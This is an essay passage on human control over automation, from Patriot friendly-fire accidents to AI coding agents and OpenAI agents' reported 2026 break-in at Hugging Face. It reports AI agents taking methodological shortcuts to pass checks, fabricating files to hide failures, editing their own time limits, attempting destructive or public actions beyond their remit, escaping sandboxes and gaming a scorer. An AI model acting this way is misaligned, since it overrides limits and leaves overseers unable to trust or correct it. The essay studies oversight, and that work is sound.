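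The Patriot crews fit this description closely. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Up to 40 American batteries took part in about 30 days of war, a total of up to about 1,200 battery-days of watching, or 600 for each friendly aircraft that needed saving. The Army admitted, in a briefing described in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

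Even people who are paying attention tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that warned them about problems, while others had only the gauges, which were always right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

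Professionals make the same mistake as students in a simulator, who have less experience than soldiers and less to lose. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who got it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Adding a second person does not seem to help much, since crews of two made about as many of these errors in later experiments as people working alone.

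People can still be a useful check. The students without a computer did very well. A person with time and an independent source of information can catch errors that a machine can't, but the Patriot crews had neither.

### Laws that require a person

Governments have often responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some say that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that these policies mostly rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. He thinks they can make things worse, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and to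 blame the official overseeing it when it goes wrong.

The US military similarly required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined it, and that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm was suitable for the job and that its proposed form of oversight worked. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would have been a demanding test for Patriot. Hawley reports that the Army knew the computer made classification errors and assumed that operators would make up for them, but never tested whether they could. A few hundred simulated attacks, with some friendly aircraft mixed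 in, would have given the Army a good idea of how often operators caught the errors.

Green's proposal is harder to apply when the alternative to an algorithm is also bad. A commander facing ballistic missiles cannot wait for a public review, and oversight that catches a third of errors may be better than no oversight. But the commander still needs to know whether oversight catches a third of errors or almost none.

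### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest operator. The crew at Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

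Ding also discusses the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending to attack, but it was climbing. The ship's displays showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out in their heads or on paper. One of the system's engineers had argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed this. The 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the system.

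The Patriot inquiries fit Elish's idea less well than one might expect. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and not been negligent. Central Command also decided not to discipline anyone over the F/A-18. An Army board, however, recommended reprimanding the officer who had brought the launchers to ready, because it thought he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

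The general's first question, though, was about the operators' lack of vigilance. Hawley and his colleagues called their study the Patriot Vigilance project, but they traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Ding traces it to the way the Army bought software. Raytheon worked from a fixed list of requirements and put off user feedback until the system was nearly complete, when its basic design was too expensive to change.

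This matters for deciding whether the accidents were inevitable. Hawley calls them normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Ding thinks the term fits the ghost tracks, which were hard to predict, but not the loss of the Tornado, since the Army already knew that its computers could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. He also doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better with just as little time and information. If he is right, the people best placed to prevent the Tornado's loss were in offices in the United States and had years to do it.

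### Control without a hand on the button

If a person with a veto can lack control, perhaps people can also have control without one. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defend this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. In this sense, a woman controls what she does if she takes an umbrella because it is raining and would have left it at home on a dry day, but not if she compulsively takes one in all weathers.

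Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does, and can understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

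Tracing can lead back to an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash to a decision to drink before driving.

An airbag meets both conditions. Drivers want it to inflate in a serious crash and not when they hit a pothole, and its engineers have made it respond to that difference. The engineers also understand how it works and can answer for it if it fails. It inflates in a few hundredths of a second, so nobody can approve it first, and giving the driver a veto would only make it worse.

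The Patriot batteries met the tracking condition for ballistic missiles, since commanders wanted the missiles stopped and the batteries stopped them. Commanders also wanted their own pilots to come home, and the batteries responded poorly to that. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, which was a strong reason not to shoot it, but the people who planned the route had not taken the Patriot batteries into account. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. Even with nobody watching the screen, a battery that could not fire into such a corridor would have tracked the reason not to shoot better than a crew with a veto.

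Tracing fails if we look only at the crew. They knew they were responsible for firing, but the Army had not told them about the errors found in tests, so they could not properly understand what their system might do. Some of the people who ran the tests and decided what to teach did know, or could easily have found out. The outcome therefore traces back to several of these people, in different offices, rather than to one person who understood the whole system.

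Critics can object that the tracking condition is too vague. The crew had a reason to protect themselves, the pilots had a reason to want them to wait, and the commanders had reasons of both kinds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not give a formula for weighing these reasons, or say how well a system must respond to them. Patriot's tracking looks good if we count the friendly sorties it spared, which were more than 99.99% of the total, but poor if we count the engagements in which it hit friendly aircraft, which were 18%. This vagueness is a problem for anybody who wants to certify a weapon, but setting a limit in advance can reduce it, for example on how many friendly aircraft a battery may hit per 100,000 sorties.

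The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet. An organisation could send one officer on a course, have him sign a form saying that he understands the system, and blame him when it fails. That would deliberately create a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the officer must actually be able to foresee the system's effects, which a signature does not prove. This is a fair answer, but confirming his understanding would require testing him on hard cases, and an organisation that wants a scapegoat has little reason to do so.

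### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have been arguing about human control over weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Their main concern, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, is weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. By that definition, a Patriot battery is arguably an autonomous weapon in automatic mode but is not one in semi-automatic mode, even if its operator approves every target the computer suggests.

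On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked governments to negotiate a treaty on this basis within one year.

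The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and Russian objections weakened the result, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Any one of the 128 members can block a decision, so some observers want countries to prepare to negotiate elsewhere. The member states have not yet agreed on a first limit that they could tighten later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did.

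A binding treaty would still have to define control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If meaningful control required only that someone approve each target, the crew that shot down the Tornado might well have complied with the treaty.

### Applying the four tests

The crews' veto passes the test of difference, because the Tornado would probably have survived if they had waited. But they lacked the knowledge to use it well, much as a person without the combination can turn a safe's dial but doesn't control whether the safe opens. The people who set the computer's criteria, the crews' training and the aircraft's routes made a larger difference and had more time to think.

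Patriot reliably stopped ballistic missiles, at least the fairly slow ones that Iraq fired, but was much less reliable at sparing friendly aircraft. The general who ordered the study considered 18% unacceptable, but the inquiries do not mention any limit the Army had set beforehand.

The crews had no realistic chance to correct the first error in time. Commanders had 11 days to respond before the second error, and their correction may have contributed to it. The Army later added incidents like those in 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley found that crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, in many of the same ways.

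The Air Force was able to stop the batteries. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so the order did no harm. It would have been dangerous if the attacks had continued, because there is often too little time to ask for permission. Getting the batteries to tell friend from foe more reliably was a much bigger change, which needed new software, displays and training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

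## AI coding agents in a biology laboratory

A biologist can spend a week checking an AI agent's data analysis, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to check a computer's decision. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as files, browsers and other programs. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work mainly by writing and running code. Scientists who tested coding agents in a computational biology laboratory had the time and records that Patriot crews lacked, but they still found it hard to tell whether an agent had done the work properly. Some writers think this need not worry us much, because companies have always depended on staff they could not fully control.

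### One fly instead of a group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes fieldwork that Passi and Singh did in the laboratory on behalf of Data & Society, an American research institute. They observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who wanted to know whether agents could do ordinary laboratory work using methods a scientist would accept. The team turned pieces of this work into a benchmark, a set of tasks that they could rerun with different agents and instructions. They set the conditions, let an agent run without watching it continuously, and then examined its output and the logs of its actions.

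One task used data from videos of fruit flies, filmed while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory does this by calculating averages for each fly and then averaging those across the group. One agent appeared to pass because its answers fell within the benchmark's margin of error. When the team checked its method, they found that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

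Suppose that one fly in five is near enough to the average for this shortcut to pass. If the team had run the task on three unrelated recordings and required a pass on each:

chance that the shortcut passes all three = (1/5)³ = 1/125, or 0.8%

So the team could probably have exposed this error by checking more outputs, without reading any logs.

The team described another error that more outputs would not always expose. In a different task, the agent labels each video frame by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging through the air. The programming language Python numbers items from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

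Suppose a leg spends 10 frames on the ground and 5 in the air during each step. The one-frame shift mislabels one frame when the leg lifts and another when it lands, which is 2 frames in 15, or 13%. But the labels still show the leg in the air for 5 frames out of 15. A team that checked only this total would miss the error however many recordings they tried. To find it, someone would have to compare some of the labels with the video.

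The lead researcher had his own quick check. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted both and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. This would catch an agent that had mixed up the legs, but it can miss labels that are off by one frame, because the lines may still alternate.

The team also argued about how much to tell the agent, much the same choice managers face with staff. Short instructions leave the agent free to pick a bad method, but detailed ones may supply so much of the method that success mainly reflects their writer's skill. The project's supervisor called this smuggling in a solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

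### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh think people can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what it can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, can control its tools and limits, and can intervene in time. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. But in the systems Passi and Singh studied, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, partly because a button for approving an action takes much less work to build than a record people can follow.

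The laboratory team could limit an agent's task, look through its records and run it again. They had much more trouble finding out why it chose a method. They could ask the agent, but an agent's account of its own reasoning may be incomplete or wrong.

The records can also be too long to read. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them, and about eight hours to read the logs from 16 such questions.

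Passi and Singh do not say how often the agents failed, so we can't tell from their study whether the single fly was a rare lapse or a common one. The team was also looking for failures, so it was more likely to find them. But its members were experts checking agents on tasks they had designed themselves. Most users have less time and know less about what a good answer would look like, so they probably miss more failures.

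### How often people just approve

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running a command that might do harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is whether people stop harmful commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions.

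| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

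Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. But even if real developers caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss nearly 60% of them.

People seem to examine bigger decisions more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but plans are also easier to judge than lines of code, and there are fewer of them to read.

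Experienced users of coding agents seem to switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Blockchain News gives figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way may be a better use of their attention, though the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

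### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

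The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The median size of the changes nearly doubled, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

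These percentages understate how much code people stopped looking at. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026:

no human review = 11 before, 32% of 310 ≈ 99 after

human review with a written comment = 39 before, 21% of 310 ≈ 65 after

People were commenting on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went in without any person reviewing them.

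The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that such measures can miss serious incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have been as good as the people they replaced, or the faults may take longer to show.

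The doubling is also not an exact measure of AI's contribution, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The researchers more cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, though it had been only about 50% even before such agents were in use. Their lower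 rate therefore partly reflects which developers use agents most, and partly a decline in review since then.

### Whether oversight wears people out

The software company ran short of reviewers' time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents also make reviewers worse at reviewing (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

They argue that an agent produces plans, code and messages faster than its user can follow, so the user gets into the habit of approving them. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about automation in 1983. Developers may then train the next version partly on what users approved. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward the agent for sounding confident, even when it is wrong.

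The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but their results do not measure loss of skill, which may take months to reverse, while people recover from a long session overnight. For evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of automation and other uses of AI, developers' own reports, and early findings from people who wrote essays with AI. They present the effect on training as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it. One of them, Samir Passi, also worked on the laboratory study, so the two sources are not independent support for each other.

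They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts. This is true, but the experienced users who interrupt Claude Code more often may be adapting already.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, most of which a good manager might use for any tired inspector. Reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, do some of the work regularly without AI, take breaks, and swap tasks. The person who approves the work should not be the one who gains from its approval.

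Their most useful suggestion for measuring control is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a laboratory plants 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 12 of them (60%) and also find 30 real errors.

estimated real errors = 30 / 0.6 = 50

If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewers have therefore missed about 20 real errors. This estimate is rough because so few errors were planted. The true catch rate could easily be 40% or 80%, which would put the total number of real errors anywhere from about 38 to 75. But the team can now estimate how far its control falls short, and can improve the estimate by planting more errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such records to judge staff.

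### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the law, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene. They must also be able to override, reverse or disregard that output. These requirements are close to what Passi and Singh ask for.

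The difficulty is in the word "effectively", because Anthropic's testers could stop any command and still let most of the dangerous ones through. Manheim and Homewood find the Act vague about oversight. They also point out that it assumes oversight works without giving evidence, and leaves standards bodies to fill in the details. An inspector who only looked for a stop button would not notice that oversight was failing, but might notice if they asked for the results of tests with planted errors.

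The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that analyses videos of flies would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

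### Managing agents like staff

If people are such poor overseers of agents, it may seem reckless to use agents at all. But people are also imperfect overseers of each other, and companies still get things done. The argument from organisations can be put as follows:

1. Companies have never fully controlled their staff.
2. They get good enough results anyway by reviewing work, limiting what each person can reach and reversing mistakes.
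3. Agents are like staff in the ways that matter for these methods.
4. So companies can manage agents well enough by the same methods.

The first premise is plainly true, and the Indian mills give the second some support.

The blog essay *The Enterprise Was Never in Control* (2026) argues that being in control of a large company is "a useful fiction", because strategies change as they pass down through layers of managers, departments duplicate each other's work, and staff hide failures in optimistic reports. On this view, agents that misread instructions or fail silently are no different from the middle managers companies already have. The essay concludes that large companies are well prepared for agents, since they already have reviews, contingency plans and ways to undo mistakes.

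But these methods are worth having only if they change results, so the essay's conclusion requires control to be partly real, which its slogan denies. The essay also gives no evidence that companies cope well with the disorder it describes. A company that survives its hidden failures may have been lucky or had weak competitors, as the worst of the Indian mills did.

The journalist Timothy Lee (not the engineer Edward Lee) makes a stronger case in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). He says the methods people use to supervise each other are costly and flawed but work well enough, and that some will work better on AI agents than on people.

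Timothy Lee puts more trust in limiting an agent's access than in having people approve every step. When he tried Claude Code, he often did not understand what it wanted to do, and he soon gave it blanket permission for common commands. He prefers the principle of least privilege, which means giving someone access only to what the task requires. A company can't apply this very strictly to an employee, who may do a dozen different jobs in a week. But it can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with only the files it needs. If the result is bad, somebody deletes the copy and starts again.

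The company can then test the code, have an experienced developer review it, and release it to 1% of users before everyone else. If something goes wrong, it can go back to the previous version. Timothy Lee thinks important decisions outside software will follow a similar pattern, in which somebody writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. If a factory takes a year to build, a month spent reviewing the plans is a small delay.

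In 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned with colleagues that competition could force companies to cut back on human checks. Timothy Lee replied that hospitals and banks already accept slow procedures because the consequences of mistakes are so serious, and that programmers freed from routine work could spend more time on reviews.

The software company's experience partly supports each side. Its developers wrote far more code with AI, but the typical reviewer still made only about three commented reviews a month, so the extra time for careful review did not appear. The company cut back human checks to meet a target it had chosen itself. However, it did not abandon them, and Timothy Lee's prediction was mainly about companies with more to lose, such as banks and hospitals.

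### Where agents differ from staff

The argument's third premise, that agents are enough like staff, needs the most testing. One difference is speed. Anthropic reports that Claude, working inside the company, once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software), which would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips if auto mode hadn't stopped it. An employee with the wrong script could have done the same damage, but people usually work slowly enough for a colleague to ask what they are doing.

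Speed matters less when somebody can undo the mistake. A bad change to code is usually reversible, but a leak can't be undone once a competitor has read the material. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

Agents also come in copies. Suppose three analysts each have a 10% chance of making some mistake, and a laboratory accepts the majority's answer.

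chance that at least two are wrong, if independent = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

chance that all three are wrong, if they share the same misconception = 10%

Three copies of an agent are closer to the second case, although they do not always behave alike, which is why the laboratory team ran tasks repeatedly. The software company's automated reviews may have the same problem. If the AI that reviews the code has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it, reviewing 84% of changes protects the company less than it seems to. But copies have an advantage over human staff, because a developer who fixes a fault in one version can fix it in all of them.

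An agent can't lose its job or go to prison. A student who secretly used one fly to represent a whole group would risk their career, which probably deters some students. Others would refuse even if nobody could find out, because they have learned what counts as good work in their field. MacIntyre would say they had joined a practice. Developers can train agents towards similar behaviour, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. Managers cannot count on the usual penalties to discourage such concealment by agents, though the law can still punish the companies that build and use them.

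Timothy Lee points out that agents are easier to restrict and record than employees. A company can log every command an agent runs, which it could hardly do with an employee's thoughts and conversations. But somebody has to read the log or build a tool that finds the important parts. And no limit on access would have prevented the agent from using one fly, since it was allowed to open that file. Manheim and Homewood explain that limits set in advance work only where people can specify what the system may and may not do, and people use agents largely because they don't want to specify every step.

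The most serious objection to Timothy Lee's argument came from one of his readers, who commented that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out. Likewise, human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve a bad plan. Agents have tried to get round limits. Sakana AI limited how long The AI Scientist, its system for automating research, could run experiments. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face from what was supposed to be an isolated test.

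Timothy Lee says that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his argument is incomplete without that doubt. It may hold for agents that are no better than their overseers at finding weaknesses in a sandbox. Companies have some experience of staff who are cleverer than their managers, but those staff usually can't try thousands of ways around a restriction in an afternoon. A company would have to retest its restrictions, including the sandbox, with each more capable model.

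None of this shows that people need complete control over agents. Nyholm argued that it becomes morally awkward to want full control over robots as they come to resemble people, because it is wrong to want full control over a person. One answer is to aim for considerable control instead. Employers, for example, are often responsible for what their staff do at work, and they can have considerable control over it without doing anything wrong. The moral worry hardly arises for a program that counts flies' steps, but considerable control is a sensible standard for such programs too. People can test whether they meet that standard only once somebody defines "considerable", for example as catching 95% of planted errors before publication.

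### When organisations need fewer people

Even if companies learn to manage AI agents as well as they manage staff, replacing staff with agents could change whom the companies serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions respond to people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, who might resign. As AI takes over people's work, institutions lose some of their reason to respond to them, even if nobody plans it. They quote an earlier warning about "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems", driven by competition between institutions to work faster and to trade with other automated companies.

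Consider a company whose directors order something that 30% of its staff refuse to do. If people do all the work, the company loses 30% of it, and the directors may have to give way. If agents do 80% of the work and never refuse:

work lost = 30% of the remaining 20% = 6%

The directors can probably accept that. On this view, the first premise of the argument from organisations overlooks how companies' incomplete control over their staff sometimes protected everyone else. The staff at Schiphol who shredded the squirrels followed their orders, but they could have refused. A perfectly obedient agent would increase its managers' control and reduce the public's.

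The argument is plausible, but it isn't clear how much of an institution's good behaviour comes from this dependence. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners can vote and have children who work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many people, the staff would keep much of their influence. The software company was only at an early stage of this process. AI wrote most of its code, but it still employed hundreds of engineers to decide what to build.

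### Applying the four tests

The scientists' instructions affected how well an agent did, and the scientists could reject an analysis that relied on one fly. This evidence comes from a few closely observed cases, with no randomised comparison like the one in the Indian mills. Anthropic's experiment provides a better measure of one kind of human control. People asked to approve commands stopped about one dangerous command in seven, so that kind of approval gave them some control, but not much.

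The laboratory had stated a margin of error before the agent ran, whereas the US Army had not stated one for friendly aircraft. But the laboratory's goal did not cover the method, and the agent met the margin with one no biologist would accept. The team could judge reliability only after including the method in the goal. The software company had a similar problem. It met its target for pull requests, but the target did not measure the quality of the extra code, and nobody limited how much could be added without human review.

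The team corrected the one-fly error in time because it was running a test and nobody was waiting to publish the result. Developers can also usually reverse a bad change if somebody notices it. Leaks and deletions are much harder to correct, so a person has to stop them beforehand, and the testers became worse at stopping dangerous commands the longer they worked.

Agents seem to pass the change-of-aim test more easily than any of the earlier cases. A scientist can give an agent a new task in a sentence, while the software company needed ten months to change how its engineers worked, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed years to turn their treaty towards climate. But an agent can accept a new aim and pursue a slightly different one, like the system that was given a time limit and extended it. The scientist then has to recognise the difference, which will be harder if the agent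 has done the analysis for years and nobody in the laboratory remembers how to do it.

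## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Companies can manage AI agents like staff only if the agents stay within the limits set for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out a week later. It has since paused training twice, and California has sued it, alleging a "loss of control".

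OpenAI did not control its agents during the test, but it kept control of its training programme in the sense that it could halt the work once it knew something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that agents under test have reached the internet |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds unusual activity on an internal server and rebuilds it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
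| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 20 September | A model in training contacts an outside chatbot |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
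| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see how far the models could go. Most of the agents' work on the break-in came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents.

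Some of the tasks may have been impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22%. At OpenAI's request, the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the week of the attack. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get those answers past it.

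### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company's alarm went off on 19 July because agents in later tests were attacking its own systems. While investigating, staff came across stolen Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in partly by luck. It would probably have heard about it eventually, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

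OpenAI had earlier chances, first with the team's discovery in May and again on 5 July, when staff dealing with an outage saw unusual activity, opened a security incident and rebuilt the affected server. The repair held for just under 47 hours before agents reached the internet again, and OpenAI didn't notice that it had failed.

Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring were part of the problem. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, and did not monitor every job in which a model used tools.

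Staff could hardly have filled the gap by reading the agents' messages. There were about 70,000, and reading one every ten seconds would take eight days without a break, about as long as OpenAI took to find out. Software has to do most of this reading, but it can be fooled. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist found the models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

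OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the break-in as unsafe. If so, it had a suitable response available and had turned it off. It had a reason to do this, because a safeguard that blocks an agent also hides what the agent can do, but that reason does not apply to an alarm that only monitors the agent. The break-in is therefore a doubtful example of a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because OpenAI omitted a precaution it could have taken.

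Other cases took longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Hugging Face may have been unusual mainly in noticing so quickly.

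### A fast alarm and a failed shutdown

On 20 September, a research model in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, much as the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open after its power went off. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

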